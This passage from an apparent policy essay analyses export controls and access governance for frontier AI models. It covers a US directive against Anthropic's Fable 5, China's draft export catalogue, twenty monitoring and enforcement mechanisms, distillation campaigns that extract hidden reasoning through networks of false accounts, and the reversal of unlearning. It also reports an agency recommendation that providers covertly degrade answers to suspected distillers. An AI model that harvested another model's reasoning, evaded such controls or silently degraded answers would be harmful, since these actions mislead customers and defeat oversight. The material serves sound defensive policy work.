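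**Did the department have the authority to send this letter?** The provision Lutnick cited lets BIS require a licence by "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for that concern, but that using the provision to require a licence worldwide for every foreign person is unprecedented. A narrower letter about users in China would have been easier to defend, though Anthropic might have found those users as hard to identify as foreign persons in general.

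The letter also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice steps in that section.

The regulations define "technology" roughly as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit this definition most clearly. But the letter named the models themselves, and according to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time the department had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also didn't identify any other item that someone would need the models to develop, produce or use.

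**Did the technology go to a foreigner?** Sending controlled technology out of the country is an export. The deemed-export rule also treats releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, it has exported them to India.

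The answer then depends on what "release" means. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that theoretical access to technology isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5 and considers it a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the model, because users get answers to their questions but never see the weights, architecture or source code. However, giving the weights to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with them probably is a release.

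The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing a program doesn't amount to a release, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't either.

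This comparison is persuasive for foreigners in the United States but less so for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an ordinary export. The better argument for users abroad is that Anthropic doesn't send the program anywhere. Distillation also takes a very large number of exchanges, so it would be a reason to restrict customers whose usage resembles distillation rather than all foreigners.

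BIS has long advised that cloud services are not exports, and that advice was still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. The House of Representatives evidently thought the agency needed more power, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

An agency can change its reading of its own rules, and a bill may only confirm a power that already exists. BIS's chip rule of November 2026 shows that BIS is willing to interpret its authority broadly. But that rule concerns chips shipped abroad, whereas Fable 5 could answer a user in Toronto without any hardware or weights leaving the United States. The theory behind the June directive therefore goes further than the one behind the chip rule, which lawyers already consider open to challenge.

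### Other legal routes, and a lawsuit without a ruling

According to the Harvard essay, American sanctions law doesn't offer a firmer basis for controlling models. The Treasury already uses the emergency-powers statute to forbid providing some cloud services to Russia. That statute covers more kinds of dealings than the export rules do, but its exemption for informational materials might cover a model's answers. Another emergency order, on information technology from foreign adversaries, addresses imports into the United States, not exports.

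Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead list models with certain technical features in 0Y521, a holding category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. Developers would then know in advance which models the government was worried about. This would answer the complaint that the June letter singled out one company, but it wouldn't settle whether using a model over the internet is an export.

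On June 23 Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in Washington, in a case that might have settled the question. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and the company said it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its work. Legion argued that the directive exceeded the department's authority, and that the models and their outputs were informational materials. It dropped its claims after the government withdrew the directive, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court ruled on the directive, and the outcome does not stop the department from sending another company a similar letter.

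Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both consider control over a model's weights much easier to justify than control over its remote use. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he doubted that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay called the directive's backing novel and uncertain. By their reasoning, the government could probably have restricted who at Anthropic handled the weights, but would have struggled to defend the part of the order that cut off ordinary customers.

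Rozenshtein points out that even a lawful control on weights would have applied mainly to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the flaw that worried the government. If the control lasted, American developers would also find it harder to recruit abroad.

### Treating an answer as an export

Export rules can also apply to the answers a model gives foreign users. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled radar component, those instructions may themselves be controlled technology. The company has plainly released the instructions, so it no longer matters whether it released the model.

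Just Security describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute and a specialist in the arms-export rules known as ITAR asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Without any jailbreaks, every model produced information that ITAR would probably control in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how much they would help a weapons maker.

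Just Security gives several reasons why the exemption for published information won't always protect a company, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. Under the arms rules, only certain ways of making something public count, so a fact from a website may not qualify. And sending an answer to one customer doesn't publish it.

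According to the article, the company running the model is the exporter because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The company could still face civil liability even if a user tricked the model. On this view, some American developers may already be breaking export law without knowing it.

Complying would be extremely difficult. An expert can need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the answer depends on the recipient. Sharing the same information might require no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. A model has to reply within seconds, usually without information about who is asking. Blocking every subject the rules cover would prevent it from answering many questions about aerospace, manufacturing and computing, while foreign competitors continued to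 answer them. A Just Security article therefore recommends that regulators concentrate on the most dangerous subjects and not expect perfect compliance.

A model's outputs are a better legal basis for export control than access to the model, but they don't support an order like the one in June. The letter named two whole models and no particular kind of answer, as the Harvard essay notes. To justify a complete ban by pointing to dangerous answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

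An output control is probably most practical inside a company. Staff may use early models that have fewer safeguards than the public version, and a controlled answer given to a foreign employee could count as a deemed export. But the employer knows its employees' nationalities and can log what they ask. Universities and defence contractors already manage similar risks with written technology control plans, which combine access rules, training and audits.

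### China's proposal

On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. Exporters would need a licence for 17 of these and could not export the other six, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The prohibited group includes certain software that writes malicious code and disguises it from detection, high-performance AI agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence systems, and models offered as services after training on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. The licensed group includes several kinds of chip design, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of the most advanced models. Core technology covers a model's weights, source code, architecture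 and important intermediate versions, as well as methods for making training or inference more efficient.

A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities at the time of export.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a broader class than core data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on such data. On that reading, a very large model trained only on public text would be exempt. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) both treat the data test as separate from the size and ranking tests. The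 lawyers' reading is more detailed and seems safer.

The computation threshold is the same as in California and in the old American entry, 4E091. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached it by October 20, and that the largest training runs used around 2×10^25 FLOP. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

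Kimi K3 shows why the two tests give such different results. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 104 billion active parameters would therefore have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations (10^26 / (6 × 1.04×10^11)), compared with about 6 trillion if all 2.8 trillion parameters were active. Chinese developers favour such sparse designs because they are short of chips, so a test based on computation alone would miss their largest models. But developers can choose the number of parameters, and ChinaTalk expects that some might stay just below 2 trillion to avoid the rule.

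The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and models could be ranked on overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or how often people use them. Rankings often differ, and a model could qualify by doing well on one narrow measure. Since the test applies at the time of export, a company could need a licence to export a model in March but not in June, if better models had come out by then.

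### Using a model and receiving one

Chinese officials distinguished between using a model and receiving its technology, a distinction that American officials blurred in June. Jincheng Tongda & Neal examines four ways of selling the same restricted model abroad.

A company needs no technology-export licence if its model runs in China and foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website. It does need one to give a foreign customer the weights, even if it keeps all the intellectual property. Putting the weights in its own data centre abroad is also an export, because the technology has left China, though the company may qualify for an automatic licence. Lightweight versions that run on phones and similar devices are outside the controls, but officials haven't said exactly how light they must be. The API exclusion applies to models in the licensed group, but it doesn't clearly extend to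 models trained on core data, which the draft would ban from export.

The proposal exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it wouldn't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded. New open releases could receive automatic licences, which would let the export go ahead once the company had registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Developers would therefore need a form of approval for new large models that they didn't need before. This would mainly give Beijing advance notice of releases, unless officials can delay or refuse approval, in which case they would control which Chinese models the rest of the world can download. ChinaTalk notes that the proposal gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

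None of the proposed bans or licence requirements is final. The comment period ended on November 15, and Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled on November 20. But since October 16, a temporary rule has required exports of all 40 technologies to be registered, including those already under way. It covers sales of technology, licences to foreigners, and deals that give a foreign company control over Chinese technology. ChinaTalk connects that last category to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after Chinese reviews.

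The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and warns that criminals or other non-state groups could attack critical infrastructure. These aims fit the entries on malicious code, but they fit those on chip design and efficient training less well, since a company that learned to train models more cheaply would be more of a commercial rival than a security threat. ChinaTalk reads those entries mainly as protection of intellectual property, and says the catalogue has become a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. An analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* sees the proposal partly as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty.

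The main worry for users abroad is future supply. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Alibaba models could face uncertainty about new releases and about running them on their own servers. The parameter threshold is likely to matter more each year. Alibaba said in September that it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the threshold.

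### Who could enforce what

| | US directive, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force June 12–30; the department may reimpose it | Proposed; only temporary registration is in force |
| Models covered | Two, by name | Any that meet a data, computation, size or ranking test |
| People barred | All foreign persons, including those in the United States | Recipients outside China without a licence |
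| Use over the internet | Needed a licence | Free for models in the licensed group |
| Weights on servers abroad | Needed a licence | An export; automatic licence possible for the developer's own data centre |
| Published weights | Not an issue, since neither model was open | Exempt once public; automatic licence possible for new releases |
| Instrument | Licence requirement, by letter | Ban for six AI technologies, licence requirement for 17 |
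| Official reason | None in the letter, which cited laws on foreign military intelligence | Preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control |

The United States could enforce a complete ban on access to Fable 5, a hosted model, almost at once because one American company, Anthropic, controlled the servers. Anyone could check whether the model was still available, and the government could undo the ban within a day. It couldn't enforce the narrower rule it had written, because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. To enforce that rule, the government would have to require identity checks for everyone, including Americans, or use a list of approved customers, as it did on June 26.

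China's October draft exempts API access, the kind of access that a government can most easily cut off. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreigners' use of Chinese models, but the draft contains no general limit. The exemption has a commercial reason, since API customers bring in revenue while the weights stay in China. However, it does not stop those customers from distilling a model by collecting its answers.

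Transfers of weights are harder to police. If a Chinese company published a restricted model without registering it, officials would notice within hours and could count the parameters in the file. They could punish the company, because it still has to do business in China, but they couldn't recall the model. If the company sent the weights privately to a customer in Dubai, officials might learn of it only from a contract, an informer or the company's own registration. The computation test would again depend largely on the developer's own figures. American officials would have had the same difficulties with 4E091, and neither country's licence rules can prevent theft of the weights.

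Individual outputs are the hardest to control from outside the provider. An inspector could read the provider's logs, but would still have to work out which of many millions of answers contained controlled information and who had received them. A government that wants to restrict dangerous answers therefore depends on the provider's own filters.

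## Can the running of a model be restricted?

Most restrictions on who may use a hosted model come from the company that runs it. The June directive against Anthropic was a rare case of a government imposing one. A provider can refuse customers by country or ownership, cap each customer's usage, and choose which data centres process their requests.

### Rules on Chinese customers

OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports API access and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the service, or offer it to others, anywhere else. For a time, programmers in China could use the API even though Beijing blocked the ChatGPT app. OpenAI then cut off that access without giving a specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. The location rule also affects people it isn't aimed at. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries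 and territories* warns customers that they may have trouble logging in while travelling and may still get an error after they return.

A location rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from signing up through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a change to its terms of service to prevent this. The terms now bar organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Hangzhou company therefore can't use Claude, and one that is 40% owned might also be barred if its ownership gives the Chinese company control in some other way. Anthropic's reasons were that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that those companies might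 distil its models.

OpenAI and Google restrict access less. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed to the Financial Times in July 2026 that they supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to China's military. Selling an H100 chip to the same subsidiaries would have required a licence because their parent companies are headquartered in China.

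OpenAI said it serves Chinese-owned companies only where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). The month before, it had cut off users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the American authorities. Google said geographic restrictions alone are easy to get around. Anthropic conceded that its own ban is hard to enforce, and had just begun closing the routes customers used to avoid it.

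It's hard to say which policy works better. When a customer signs up under its own name, the provider knows whom to watch, and the customer has something to lose if it is caught breaking the terms. But until it is caught, the customer has a lawful supply of answers. Anthropic's ban removes that supply and gives a determined company a reason to hide its identity.

Providers also limit how many requests a customer can make. According to the documentation that Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic allowed a customer in its lowest API tier 50 requests a minute and one in its fourth tier 4,000. At 50 a minute, a single account would need 222 days of nonstop use to make the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to fraudulent accounts. Together, the 24,000 accounts involved could in principle have made them in under 14 minutes. A limit on each account therefore does little to restrain someone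 with many accounts, unless the provider can tell that the accounts are connected.

Some providers let customers choose where their requests run. Anthropic, for example, lets them choose between the United States and anywhere. Ansari points out that the resulting records show where a request entered and where the provider sent it, but don't prove which machine processed it.

### Twenty mechanisms

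Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compiled a list of twenty ways to govern the running of a model. Six monitor use, seven verify that records or claims about it are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated them on the same scale as in an earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The ratings are based on academic papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's cloud service, with a lighter survey of Amazon's. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

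| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying accounts, filtering answers, limiting requests, suspending customers |
| Near-term (2 to 3 years) | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Requires R&D (5 to 10 years) | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

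"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider uses the commercial components. For instance, providers count tokens to bill customers, but a regulator who wanted to rely on the count would still need a way to check it.

Ansari therefore also asked whom each mechanism would stop. The paper considers four kinds of adversary: the developer, the company that runs the model (the "deployer"), the user, and someone who trains the model further. It considers each at three levels of capability, the highest being a state. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against an unsophisticated user, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state.

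None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Seventeen are inadequate because they depend on a platform's records, filters and limits, and such a state uses its own machines instead. The other three offer partial protection: proof from secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on a model's reasoning and its requests to other software, and limits on requests. The partial rating for limits on requests seems generous. Ansari argues that the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips of its own wouldn't.

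These are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater independently scored the readiness of seven of the twenty, chosen at random, agreeing on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but this falls to 0.53 if near misses are counted as disagreements. With only seven items, one different answer could change either figure a lot. The check covered the readiness ratings, so the 240 judgements about adversaries appear to be Ansari's alone. The main finding about states doesn't depend much on the scoring, because it follows from who controls the machines.

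### Willing providers, unwilling ones and private copies

A provider can use nearly all the deployable mechanisms to enforce a restriction on a model it hosts itself. The hard part is recognising the people it means to exclude.

A provider may be unwilling to enforce restrictions because it profits from barred customers, or because its own government wants it to serve them. It can switch off its filters and keep false records. Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms adequate against the least capable deployers, presumably because a small company often builds on a larger provider's platform and the larger provider can cut it off. Ansari rates only secure hardware and signatures adequate against moderately capable deployers. For example, a reseller of Claude can't forge Anthropic's signature. But signatures don't protect against a provider that holds the signing key, and major providers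 don't yet offer the secure-hardware proof for their models.

Competition between providers makes it harder to restrict who can run open-weight models. Seven companies sold access to Kimi K3 on its release day. If six of them had refused a customer, the seventh could still have served them, so access is only as restricted as the least careful provider makes it.

Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately has no provider. Ansari distinguishes safeguards trained into the weights, which further training can remove, from separate controls such as an outside filter or a limit on requests. The separate controls still apply if the altered model runs on someone else's platform, but not if it runs on the user's own machines, where the only practical limit is the number of chips the user has.

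The table applies this to the main measures. It draws on Ansari's ratings but is simpler, and some entries are judgements.

| Measure | Hosted by a willing provider | Hosted by an unwilling provider | Downloaded and run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and request records | Useful against most users | Provider can withhold or falsify them | None |
| Limits on requests | Effective per account | Provider can waive them | Only the owner's chips limit use |
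| Filters on answers | Effective against ordinary users | Provider can switch them off | Owner can leave them out |
| Proof of which model ran | Possible within a few years | Useful if an outsider can insist on it | Only if the owner agrees to a check |
| Suspension | Within minutes | Needs power over the provider or its suppliers | Impossible in practice |

### The answers as a leak

Even a willing provider can lose part of its model through the answers it sells, because customers can keep them and train on them.

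Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed the 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or 1% of the total. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gave it a signal for training its own model. It also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

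Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. In Moonshot's case, details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check it.

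A single request from such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as a careful data analyst. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became diplomatic in July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform to do this and had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. According to TechCentral, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that such companies could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List.

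Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's performance came from its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and said the charge had no factual or legal basis. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but its statement, as reported in The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*, named no company. Even if the ministry is right, those companies may have acted differently, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight and an American company can run them on its own machines and collect their answers without opening false accounts. Each model's licence determines whether this is permitted.

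In September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development, likely with Beijing's knowledge, and that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Not all the details are reliable. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

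OpenAI also reported a campaign that month to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The campaign began by the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

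Fable 5 went on sale in June and was offline for 18 days, and Kimi K3 was out by the end of July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks of access to Fable 5. That left little time for pre-training, so Fable 5's answers would have mattered mainly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference. Two American companies and three agencies have accused Moonshot of distillation, which makes it fairly likely that Moonshot used American models' answers in some way. None of them has shown how much of Kimi K3's ability came from those answers.

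### Defences in the autumn

Providers have concentrated on protecting their models' hidden reasoning, which can contain useful steps that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic had restricted how customers can reuse its models' reasoning, trained classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and become quicker at linking accounts that act together. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said the safeguards wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases.

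These measures also affect honest customers. Some developers had to adapt their software, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for certain requests it blocks, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive, but customers whose requests are blocked by mistake may also have to pay. Anthropic also said it had turned away business amounting to trillions of paid tokens.

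OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported in November that automated attacks had recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held for each attempt, an attacker would now need about 500 attempts per success instead of about two. A million attempts would still yield 2,000 pieces of reasoning, twice the number of examples that researchers have used to fine-tune highly capable models, so the provider would have to notice the attempts and close the accounts well before they reached a million. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

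OpenAI's figure comes from a laboratory test, while Anthropic's is an estimate of what happened on its own platform. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and its figure doesn't show whether distillers moved to other providers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that conversations bought from third parties are also hard to stop. An account check doesn't help if the customer who had the conversation was genuine.

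The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could work well against a real campaign, but if the suspicion is wrong, it would be a worse mistake than a refusal, because the customer may rely on the altered answers without knowing they are degraded. By contrast, customers get a notice when Anthropic switches them from Fable 5 to a weaker model.

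### How much ability passes this way?

Nobody outside the companies can judge the result of distillation with much confidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that it depends partly on how many answers the distiller obtains and how much compute it has to train on them. The number of exchanges alone is therefore a poor guide to the result.

A rough calculation shows why people can describe the same campaign so differently. Suppose Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, or about 7 billion tokens. At 2×10^25 FLOP, ChinaTalk's figure for the largest Chinese runs, training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would use about 32 trillion tokens. The distilled material would be only about one part in 5,000 of the training data, but it could be a large share of the examples used to train the model to write software or use tools.

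The best evidence would come from training two copies of the same model with equal compute, giving only one of them the stronger model's answers, and testing both on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI has run a similar experiment. It trained one student model on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on what ordinary users see, including summaries of the reasoning. The first student usually did better after initial training. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most compute tested, and the other student did better with less compute (OKDiario, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, 2026). Hiding the reasoning may therefore help less than the drop from 54% to 0.2% suggests. The experiment also can't show how much a student learns from ordinary answers, because no student was trained without the teacher's output.

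The autumn defences may provide a second kind of evidence. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, that gap should grow once the supply of distilled data falls by 90% or more. But the November chip rule took effect at almost the same time, and a chip shortage would also widen the gap. Comparing progress across subjects could separate the two effects. Losing distilled data should hurt most in coding and tool use, where the distillation campaigns concentrated, while a chip shortage should slow progress more evenly.

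The answer also matters for chip policy. Anthropic argues that much of China's AI progress depends on American models, so observers are wrong to take that progress as proof that chip controls have failed. It adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits distillation too. Anthropic has an interest in this reading because it supports the controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Its point about chips is sound for large campaigns, but a company can train on a small set of answers with modest hardware.

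### Checking customers or reading their questions

A know-your-customer duty requires a bank to establish who its clients are. Egan and Heim have proposed such a duty for companies that supply compute for advanced AI development, and Ansari considers extending it to the running of models. This would be harder because a customer renting chips for a training run is usually a large, identifiable company that stays for a long time, whereas a model provider receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. Providers currently verify accounts and keep logs, but this falls short of a full customer check.

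The case for a legal duty to verify customers' identities is strongest against networks of false accounts. Anthropic found one proxy service running more than 20,000 of them at once. If each had needed a verified identity, the service would have had to obtain more than 20,000 identities and replace them as Anthropic banned accounts. Some people would sell theirs, but buying them would raise the service's costs. A duty common to all providers would also stop a barred customer from moving to whichever one has the weakest checks.

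Identity checks create a privacy risk because providers would hold identity documents alongside records of what people asked. Users put medical problems, legal troubles and unpublished work into these systems. A leak could expose all of it under their real names, and a government could demand it. People without suitable documents would lose access. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance rather than to financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws permit monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need.

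Checking a customer's identity and reading their requests are separate intrusions, and a government could require the first without the second. Anthropic traced the three campaigns largely through internet addresses, technical details and infrastructure. This suggests a provider can do much of the investigation without anyone reading ordinary conversations, although it must analyse some content to recognise repeated requests and keep records for a while. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers have none kept, which protects their privacy but leaves investigators less evidence.

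Requiring identification only from resellers and businesses that buy in volume seems worth the burden, because they are fewer than individual users, already sign contracts, and can supply the most data to a distiller. Individuals could keep using a model without showing a passport, and the provider would look for groups of small accounts that share payment details or act in coordination. Requiring identification from everyone would catch more of those groups, but it would burden hundreds of millions of people to find thousands of accounts.

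This may be the only stage where many countries have much influence. They have no large training clusters to regulate, as Ansari notes, but they can set conditions for companies that serve their residents. Those conditions wouldn't apply to a model that someone has already downloaded, and each new check on hosted models gives customers who value their privacy another reason to download one.

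## Can a dangerous ability be withheld while the rest of the model stays available?

A customer whose identity is known may still ask for help that a provider would rather not give, such as code for a cyberattack. Most dangerous abilities also have honest uses, so withholding one nearly always prevents some legitimate work.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe misuse as a chain of events in which someone acquires an ability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Societies mostly intervene late in this chain, for example by punishing crimes, because by then they know more about what the person did. Restricting the ability is less targeted, because the provider has to decide before it knows how the person will use it.

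Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting an ability is easiest to justify when later measures don't work well enough, the possible harm is large, and a well-targeted method exists. One of their examples is new poisons. In 2021 two researchers had a drug-discovery model look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. It is hard to protect a population from an unknown poison, and punishment comes too late. Fraudulent emails are a weaker case, because a model can't easily distinguish them from ordinary marketing.

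### Harm prevented and use lost

Anderljung and Hazell call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios. Let M be the total harm from misuse and U the total value of legitimate use. Suppose a restriction prevents a fraction m of the harm and destroys a fraction u of the value. The Value Ratio is M/U and the Targetedness Ratio is m/u. (Their verbal definition of the second ratio is upside down, but their equation has it this way round.) The product is

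(M / U) × (m / u) = mM / uU,

which is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

Suppose a model's help with biology is worth $100 million a year to honest users, and the expected harm from misuse is $10 million. If a filter flags 90% of the misuse and 20% of the legitimate requests, refusing everything it flags prevents $9 million of harm but loses $20 million of value, a ratio of harm prevented to value lost of 0.45. If a weaker model answers the flagged requests instead, and honest users get 80% of the usual value from it, the loss falls to $4 million and the ratio rises to 2.25. This assumes the weaker model is no use to criminals.

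The calculation is no more reliable than the estimate of M, and nobody has a reliable estimate for rare catastrophes. If the true expected harm were a tenth of the figure above, even the gentler filter would fail the test.

### Leaving knowledge out, or taking it out later

The earliest step developers can take is to remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did this with violent and sexual images when it built DALL-E 2, an image generator.

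O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the method by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They filtered out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question, for instance through a search tool.

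Filtering also works better on facts than on skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing a good one, so a developer can't remove the first ability by deleting a few subjects. Some abilities appear without any training aimed at them. Anthropic's Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

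Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model by adjusting its weights until it answers badly on the chosen subject, which researchers call unlearning. This costs far less than training again, but the results so far are poor. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested leading unlearning methods against 11 kinds of attack and found that the unlearning could be undone within 16 steps of further training. A model that relearns a subject so quickly has probably kept most of the knowledge. Customers of a hosted model can't adjust its weights this way unless the provider sells that service, so the weakness matters most for open-weight models.

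### Teaching the model to refuse

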